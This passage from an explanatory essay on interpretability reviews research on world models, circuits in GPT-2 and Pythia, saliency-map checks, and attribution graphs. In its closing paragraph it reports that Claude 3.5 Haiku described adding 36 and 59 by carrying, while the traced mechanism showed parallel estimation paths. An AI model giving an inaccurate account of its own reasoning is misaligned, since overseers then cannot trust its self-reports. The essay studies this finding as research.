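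Vafa and colleagues' data don't support their claim that models with better scores on the probe also do better on new tasks. They took ten networks, five of them already trained on Othello moves, and trained them on three new tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs. They combined the two probe scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported correlations with the networks' errors of 0.46, 0.61 and 0.97, without saying whether these were positive or negative. When recalculated from the paper's own scores, the correlations are almost the same size and are positive, which means that networks with higher ratios made larger errors.

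Erratic predictions can produce a high ratio. One recurrent network without earlier training had a D-IB of 0.99 because it rarely treated different boards alike, but it also rarely treated identical boards alike (R-IB 0.23). Its ratio was by far the highest, yet it had the largest errors on two of the three tasks. Training on Othello moves lowered the ratio for four of the five network types but improved all five on every new task. The transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%. The networks had therefore learned something useful about the board from predicting moves, and this ratio is not a good guide to whether a model will handle a new task. The result of the force experiment is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the ratio.

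### A good map and a lost taxi

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a surprisingly good map inside the taxi model trained on random walks. The researchers could read the taxi's location correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, and the complete set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. Given the model's state and a turn, a probe identified the next intersection in 89% of cases, even for starting intersections left out of the probe's training.

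The model also uses this map. The researchers edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to an intersection one move from its goal. In 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct final move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections. A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their goal fell from 94% to 23%.

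The illegal turns come mainly from errors in how the model represents the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of the same activations, so when the signal for the true location is weak, another intersection can interfere. The interference is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. But the signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations make up 0.1% of positions on rides like those in training, but 5.4% in the test used to produce the distorted map, where they account for 57% of the illegal turns. Repeated detours lead to the same kind of situation.

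Beckmann and colleagues also reconsidered the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the activations showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore mean that the taxi gets lost later, on a difficult continuation, rather than that the model has treated one place as two.

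The repair they tried was only partly successful. They strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move:

| | Original model | With a stronger location signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of rides with detours still failed. The original training may be part of the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one pass through the data, which is what the 2024 study used, is generally not enough for performance to level off. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a narrower network of the design used in that paper succeeded on 77.5% of rides with detours, though its compression score was no higher than the original's.

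Their defence doesn't extend to the models trained on efficient routes. For the shortest-path model, they could read the location at least 90% of the time for only 13% of intersections, and the full set of legal turns for only 18%. The model tracks compass directions but represents the street map poorly, which fits the collapse in its performance after a single detour.

### Searching for illegal chess moves

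In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched directly for mistakes in 24 chess models, whereas the taxi's detours were not designed to cause them. They call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample is enough to refute soundness. This definition also avoids the 1% threshold of the earlier tests, which they criticise as arbitrary. Their attacking program always plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

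None of the models was sound, although the best ones made legal moves up to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. The attack produced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in only about 39% of games that began with familiar openings. When games began with 10, 20 or 30 random moves by each player, its failure rate rose to 67%, 79% and 86%, so its lower rate depended partly on staying close to positions that people reach. The model trained on random games failed even more often, so random training data doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rules reliably, even though it helped in the taxi and Othello experiments.

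Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attack that chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible, but it was much weaker. When it caused an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the board the probe read. For the models trained on the largest data sets to predict only the next move, this was true in more than 80% of cases. The right board was readable, but the model's move didn't follow from it. They read the board from the last layer, where editing Othello-GPT's board also has no effect, so these models may still use a board at an earlier layer.

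### No certified domain, or a narrower one?

On one reading of these results, the models have no domain in which they are certified to work. They score well on tests because they stay near familiar sequences, and a user can't tell from a readable state where the good performance will end. The shortest-path taxi model fits this reading well. It produces excellent routes when nobody disturbs it, but researchers haven't found an accurate map inside it, so the only reason to rely on it is its test record on undisturbed rides.

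Alternatively, a model may have a certified domain that is smaller than a successful probe suggests. The random-walk taxi model is the best candidate. Researchers know much of how it finds legal turns, have shown by intervention that it uses its map, and can describe where it goes wrong. A user could avoid the worst cases by counting the moves and estimating the distance left, without knowing the correct turn. But about 43% of the illegal turns in the test of long rides happened outside those cases. Since 8.5% of those rides contained an illegal turn, a user who followed this rule would still meet one in roughly 3.6% of rides, so the rule lowers the risk but doesn't certify the model in the remaining cases.

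A domain also has to specify the task. The random-walk model's map is good evidence about which turns are legal, but it doesn't show that the taxi will arrive, which also depends on the compass. It also doesn't show that the route will be short, because the model learned from random walks and its routes wander. Similarly, we could have grounds to trust a model that fits ellipses to predict a planet's next position but not the force on it. The chess models show that restricting the domain to familiar situations isn't enough. An opponent who plays only legal moves can lead a game from a common opening into a position where the model makes an illegal move.

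## Does a mechanism found on some inputs carry over to others?

The rules of chess and a map of Manhattan cover every possible case, so researchers can say exactly which inputs a claim about a model of either one applies to. Nothing comparable exists for ordinary language. To learn how a language model does something, researchers usually write a few sentence templates, fill them with different words, and look for a circuit that accounts for the model's answers. That circuit may not account for its answers to sentences built differently. One of the best-studied examples of this approach is a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small.

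### Who got the drink?

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Researchers call the task *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to a circuit that appears to work in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far: John, Mary, John.
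2. Remove any name that appears more than once, which is John.
3. Output the name that is left, which is Mary.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They fall into seven types, each with its own job:

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name has appeared before |
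| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The last word, "to" | Picks up these signals and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Backup name mover | The last word | Does the same job if researchers disable the main name movers |
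| Negative name mover | The last word | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |

Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit behaves like the whole model, whether it leaves out anything the model uses, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. They concluded that the results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

The three steps do not depend on the place, the object or the order of the names. If they fully described what the model does, a user could expect it to handle any sentence in which exactly one of two names appears twice.

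### When both names appear twice

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences that the three steps can't solve. One version of the prompt adds "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the part where John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so step 2 removes both and leaves no name to output. A longer version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes three mentions of Mary. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would answer "John".

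The researchers measured the preference for the right name with the *logit difference*,

d = log P(Mary) − log P(John),

and scored the circuit by dividing its average difference by the model's:

faithfulness = d of the circuit / d of the whole model.

A score of 1 is ideal. These are the averages over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
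| One (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 still preferred the right name when both names appeared twice. Nainani and colleagues report that it did so about 89% of the time, but that figure is calculated from the average logit difference between the names, not by counting prompts. If "Mary" and "John" were the only options, a difference of 2.118 would give "Mary" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.118), or 89%. The same conversion gives 97% for the original prompts and 77% for three mentions.

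The scores above 1 are a bad sign because they mean that the circuit does the task better than the model it should explain. This happens because researchers test a circuit by running the model with all activity outside the circuit replaced by its average, so that only the circuit can respond to the particular prompt. In the original prompts only John appears twice, and paths to the duplicate token heads from other words hardly affected the answer, so the circuit leaves them out. When Mary also appears twice, the whole model detects both repeats, and the signal about Mary counts against the right answer. The test removes that signal, so the circuit detects only John's repeat, suppresses John and answers "Mary" almost every time.

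One S-inhibition head, 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), shows the effect. In the whole model, it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives the second "John" more than twice as much. Someone who saw only the circuit's near-perfect results could have wrongly concluded that the three-step account also explains these sentences.

Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on each version of the prompts to find out what GPT-2 does with them. Both times, they found the same 26 heads as in the original circuit. That circuit had 110 connections, and they had to add only those from the extra mentions of Mary, 10 for prompts with two mentions and 20 for prompts with three. The new circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.77 and 0.79, so they account for a little under four fifths of the model's preference.

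The heads and most of their individual functions carried over, but the three-step description did not. Both names now trigger suppression, so something else must determine which one the model outputs. Two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour the second "John" even in the whole model. This helps explain why the model is usually right, but not why these heads favour John.

The model also did better when Mary came first in the prompt. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the researchers think the model chooses between the names there. It is hard to see how that would produce the right answer, because such a head in the original circuit feeds the signal that suppresses a name, so more attention to Mary should make "Mary" less likely. Nainani and colleagues left the details to later research.

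### A separate circuit for each prompt

A circuit found by averaging over many prompts could combine several mechanisms that share the same heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a circuit for each prompt separately. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among these, it splits the activity the head receives into contributions from earlier components. It ranks the contributions by how much they affect which word the head attends to, then removes them one by one, strongest first, until the head stops attending to that word. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend to it. The method then repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals, working back towards the input. Unlike attribution graphs, which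 also trace a single prompt, it doesn't need a substitute for the model.

To compare the circuits for two prompts, the researchers used

distance = 1 − (signals in both circuits) / (signals in either circuit),

and grouped prompts whose circuits were close together. The prompts came in 15 wordings, and in each wording the right answer could be the first or the second of the two names.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups according to wording. A mechanism worked out from one wording is therefore more likely to carry over to other wordings in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-160M, but a researcher could not have predicted this from the task alone.

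In GPT-2, many signals were the same for both orders. The main difference was in what reached head 9.9, one of the name movers. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the word "to", and the match leads head 9.9 to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first name, "Justin", so this signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 depends on vaguer cues about sentence structure.

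Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already seen a similar split with a different method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They compared a prompt beginning "When John and Mary" with one beginning "When Mary and John", both with the answer "Mary". The same types of head were active in both, but the answer came through a feature for names that follow "and" in the first prompt, and through a feature for the person a text is mainly about in the second. They studied only this pair of prompts, so the later result for GPT-2 is much better supported, but both methods showed the same difference between the two orders.

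Franco and colleagues also found the split in other languages when they gave the multilingual model mGPT prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, because the same components often carried language-specific signals.

In these experiments, explanations of single outputs exposed the limits of a general account. The list of heads and the three-step description are the same for both orders of the names. Only a comparison of individual prompts showed that one head does the same job with different information in each order. Both routes may carry out the same three steps, but reliance depends on whether they fail on the same sentences. If the label "second item in a parallel pair" is accurate, that route may depend on the two names appearing side by side. The three steps don't require this, so a person who knew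 only those steps would have no reason to test sentences that introduce John and Mary separately.

This evidence also has limits. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. Only 63% of GPT-2's signals and 31% of Gemma-2 2B's had descriptions that fitted them better than random text in a statistical test. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. They also traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so these circuits provide no evidence about how the models make mistakes.

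### Errors that the circuit doesn't make

A user most needs to understand the model on the inputs it gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce GPT-2's errors as well as its right answers. They had GPT-2 choose between the two names in each prompt and counted how often a circuit made the same choice. They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds found by automatic methods, replacing activity outside each circuit with its average. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

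Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 on a faithfulness measure much like the one above, but it reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2's errors. Since there were only two names to choose from, it answered the other 84.8% of those prompts correctly.

Average scores hide this because errors are rare when the model has only two choices. GPT-2 made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts. A short program that carried out the three steps would always pick the right name, so it would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of those prompts, even though it is not a neural network. High agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works as GPT-2 does.

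The circuits might match the model's errors less often because those errors are near-ties, which any small omission could tip the other way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the errors with right answers that were equally close. This removed much of the gap on some other tasks, but on indirect object identification a gap remained for every circuit. In a small model that completes the documentation of computer programs, however, one automatically found circuit matched errors slightly more often than right answers (69.4% versus 65.6%).

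Heads left out of the original circuit account for much of what it missed. The researchers searched for heads to restore and chose 63 additions, each one head at one position in the sentence. On the 26,000 prompts, which they had not used in the search, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, but its agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. It matched about 137 more errors and about 106 fewer right answers than the original circuit. In one example, the restored heads made a name mover copy "Katie" less and a negative name mover suppress "Katie" more, so the circuit predicted "Vanessa", as GPT-2 had.

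So heads outside the three-step account sometimes determine the answer even in sentences of the original form. The account therefore does not satisfy the first premise for relying on the model for an untested input, which is that a known algorithm produces the model's output throughout the domain.

### A drink and a set of keys

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines which prompts GPT-2 small fails on. The 300 generated prompts used eight different objects, such as "a drink", "the ball" and "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In four more sets of generated prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% each time.

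The researchers let GPT-2 continue the sentence freely and counted any first word except the right name as a failure, which is stricter than scoring a choice between two names. Even a sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the guard" would fail, so the result doesn't show that the model confused the two people. Still, a user who expected the right name would have got something else nine times out of ten, after a change that shouldn't matter if the model follows the three steps.

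Moghadasi and Ghaderi then searched for a cause among 24,576 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer. The feature that best separated failures from successes was about 56 times as active on failed prompts, and its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys. Removing the feature did not help, since the model got 3 of the 45 prompts right before the change and 2 afterwards. The test therefore did not support the explanation suggested by the label, that the word "keys" activates a concept of encryption and disrupts the model's search for the name. The feature also did not rank first in any of the other four sets of prompts.

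The effect of the word "keys" is therefore much better established than any explanation of it. Removing one feature in one layer can't rule out a cause that involves several features or an earlier layer. But a user who had accepted the simple explanation would have been wrong to expect it to lead to a fix, and perhaps also wrong about which other words to avoid.

### A circuit for singular and plural verbs

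Some mechanisms carry over much better. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification, using held-out prompts built from 27 sentence frames and 40 names. A small part of the activity at the second mention of the repeated name was enough to identify the right answer, and the answer it gave matched the model's choice on 95% to 100% of those prompts.

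The most detailed test of this kind concerns another piece of grammar. An English verb has to agree with its subject and not with the nearest noun, as in "the key to the cabinets is" and "the keys to the cabinet are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for this, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head, in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model. Ten neurons respond to a plural subject, the head carries this information to the position just before the verb, and the other eight raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs.

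They found the circuit using sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". To test it, they paired each sentence with one that differed only in the number of the subject, here "The guards near the doctors". They ran the model on the first sentence, gave the circuit the activity it has on the second, and measured how far the choice of verb moved:

sufficiency = (G₁ − G₂) / (G₁ − G₃).

G₁ is the model's preference for the first sentence's verb form, measured as a difference in log probability. G₂ is the same preference after the swap, and G₃ is the preference when the model reads the second sentence normally. On the original sentences, these averaged 3.48, −2.30 and −3.48. Sufficiency is the swap's effect as a share of the effect of actually changing the subject, so it was (G₁ − G₂)/(G₁ − G₃) = 5.78/6.96, or 83%.

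The researchers then altered the sentences in six ways, with 192 pairs for each:

| Alteration | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives before the other noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
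| Opening remark | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

Sufficiency was also 82% with new subjects, 85% with new verbs and 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. These results support carrying the mechanism over to new sentences much better than right answers alone would, because the researchers tested the circuit itself on every kind of sentence. Their test also avoids the artefact that made GPT-2's circuit look so good, since the rest of the model runs normally during the swap.

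The adverb is the only exception among the six alterations. The researchers suggest that the circuit's last eight neurons may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun. In a different test, they took the circuit's activity from very short sentences such as "The guard" and inserted it into longer ones. Sufficiency was only 53% to 59%, although swaps in the other direction worked well.

Yao and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Setting the circuit's activity to its average on the original sentences removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb, so other parts of the model contribute too. The 78% is an average across sentences, so it doesn't show which sentences the circuit accounts for.

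### What a right answer on a new sentence shows

Pythia-1b still chose the right verb when an adverb came before it, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Its average preference for the right verb was 3.70 with the adverb, slightly stronger than the 3.48 without it. But swapping the agreement circuit's activity no longer reversed the preference, which stayed at +0.56, so the known circuit accounted for less than half of the effect. Someone who knew about the circuit but saw only the model's output could not have detected this difference, and might think that the circuit had worked again.

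Training can change the mechanism behind a behaviour in the same way. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement was 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% after 143,000. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject. By the end, a head in layer 13 was by far the most important. Someone who updated the model and checked only its answers could easily have kept using an outdated explanation.

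A right answer is weak evidence about the mechanism because several mechanisms can produce it. It can even be evidence against the proposed mechanism. When John and Mary both appear twice, the three steps leave no name to output, so GPT-2's preference for "Mary" shows that something else is involved.

A circuit is best treated as a hypothesis about a stated range of inputs, and a task's name is too vague to define that range. "Indirect object identification" covers prompts with either order of the names, any object and any number of mentions, and each of these turned out to affect GPT-2's mechanism or its answers. Researchers should instead define the range by listing what they varied while testing the mechanism. For the agreement circuit, the range would include sentences with an extra adjective or an opening phrase and exclude those with an adverb before the verb. Researchers should also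 report what the test measured, because a circuit can reproduce a model's average preference but not most of its errors.

Extending the range requires another experiment on the mechanism, which can take little computing time. Yao and colleagues needed only a second or two to measure sufficiency on a set of sentences. But such an experiment requires access to the model's activations, which many users of commercial models don't have. For a sentence outside the published range, those users can rely on the model only as far as its test record on similar sentences justifies.

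## Does a per-input explanation tell right outputs from wrong ones?

A user whose sentence falls outside the range that researchers have studied could still ask for an explanation of the model's answer to it. To help them decide whether to rely on the answer, the explanation has to match what the model computed, and it has to look different when the answer is wrong. The second requirement is a matter of probability. If E is what the explanation shows, then

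odds that the output is right, given E = odds before seeing E × P(E | right) / P(E | wrong).

If E is as common with wrong outputs as with right ones, the fraction is 1 and the user has learned nothing about whether the output is right. Nudging the digits of 27 + 45 fully met the first requirement but failed the second.

### Scrambling the network

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution that scores each pixel of an image. People often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that stays the same doesn't explain how the trained network recognised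 one.

The plain gradient map, which records how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, passed this test. *Guided backpropagation* failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. It computes the gradient in much the same way but discards negative values as it works back through the network.

*Integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the method also shows whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and that pattern stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers, a change that someone looking only at the outline would have missed.

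In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, so they misread about nine in ten handwritten digits. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still traced the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model, produced similar pictures.

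Later work partly changed these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the images. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. One likely reason for the earlier failure is that almost any method will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one.

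Passing such a check shows little. The gradient passes, but it can't distinguish the two adders on 27 + 45, because it is the same method as nudging digits.

### A hospital tag that nobody was looking for

Users often hope an explanation will reveal a false cue, as LIME did when it highlighted the snow behind the wolves. But many of the students in that experiment had already thought of snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user doesn't know what to look for.

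The researchers trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. Before training, they added a false cue, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the images of one class. To test a model, they added the cue to images it had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

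For images with a tag, the ideal explanation of a faulty model highlights the tag and nothing else. The researchers measured how closely each method's map resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. They did the same for normal models, where highlighting the tag is a false alarm:

| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
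| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the model depended on it or ignored it. For dogs, the gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the normal model than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag would have given a user little reason to conclude that the model was faulty. Nobody had altered these explanations to deceive users; deliberate alteration is a separate danger.

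A user who doesn't suspect the tag might also look only at images without one. On those images, the maps for faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ between faulty and normal models. But someone deciding whether to use a model rarely has a normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and all the methods did poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there.

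They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who knew nothing about possible false cues, the median without explanations was 4 for both the normal and the faulty model. With SmoothGrad maps, the median for the normal model was still 4, while the median for the faulty one dropped, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. It fell to 2 only among people who knew about possible false cues and had a tool for testing whether the model used a concept they named.

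*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It introduces a different way of comparing explanations and concludes that some types may be effective at revealing unknown cues. This method also compares models that use a false cue with models that don't, so it is better suited to choosing a type of explanation than to judging one output.

### Opposite models with the same score

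These failures might be faults of particular methods, which better ones could avoid. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a whole family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this family have two properties:

- They are *complete*, meaning that they meet the first of Lundberg and Lee's three conditions: Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where E[f(X)] is the model's average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
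- They are *linear*. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Completeness means the scores account for the whole output, but users often want to know how the output would change if one feature changed a little. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether the hospital tag matters.

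Suppose three models estimate an applicant's chance of approval from income alone. The applicant earns 50,000, the baseline is an income of zero, and the output follows a straight line between the values shown. Completeness then fixes the score as f(50) − f(0):

| Income in thousands | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 50 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
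| 60 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Score for income | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.30 |

Income gets the same score in models A and B, although earning more would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C give the same output as each other for anyone earning 40,000 or more, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score depends on what the model does at zero income, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

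The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input, we can give the score any value by changing the function far away, where the baseline has some weight. So for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the proof can use models that depend on only one feature.

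This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also requires models flexible enough to behave differently inside that neighbourhood than outside it. Moderately large neural networks are this flexible, but the scores do give the right answer for linear models, which are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours. Its *specificity* is the chance that it correctly recognises the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* is the chance that it correctly recognises the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For every such test,

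specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce a model like B. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested how well the scores showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit records. No method did well on images, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is a harsh test because a single pixel seldom matters much.

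People do draw the conclusions the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of survival, but this doesn't follow from the scores alone.

### Asking the model directly

The applicant could simply run the model again with an income of 60,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query once a user has a concrete question, and they prove how well it works. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than L per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether changing that feature by up to δ ever moves the output by at least ε. According to their formula, n random trials never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability

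1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 trials would give a chance of over 90%.

The result of a direct query can't be wrong about what the model does, because it is the model's own output. Whether the query exposes an error depends on what the user asks and knows, as the different changes to 27 + 45 showed. An applicant who discovered that model B penalises higher incomes would have good reason to doubt it, but a query about a less familiar feature might return a number nobody could judge.

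### Tracing the steps in between

Attribution scores connect the input to the output and skip everything between them. At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to trace the intermediate steps for one prompt, which they call an *attribution graph*. It takes five steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, few of which are active at once. Each reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from that layer on.
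2. Run the substitute on the prompt, add back whatever it gets wrong as "error" terms, and hold the model's attention fixed at the values it had on this prompt.
3. Draw a graph linking the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the output. The strength of a link is Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of the earlier feature and wₛₜ is the weight connecting it to the later one.
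4. Remove the links and features with little influence, and group the rest by meaning. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Suppress groups of features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

On its own, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. After step 2 the match is exact, but the error terms guarantee that, so the match isn't evidence that the substitute works the way the model does. The evidence comes from the last step, in which the researchers switched off individual features. The graph's estimate of each feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect. The substitute predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

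A user can learn more from an intermediate step than from a highlighted word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. A doctor who saw the graph would know which diagnosis led to the suggestion and could disagree with that diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this single case is no reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

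A correct intermediate step may also not be the only cause of an answer. When the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so this path did affect the answer. But the graph also contained a link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

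### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the sum as "near 92". Another uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They caution against reading too much into such neat results, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

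When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

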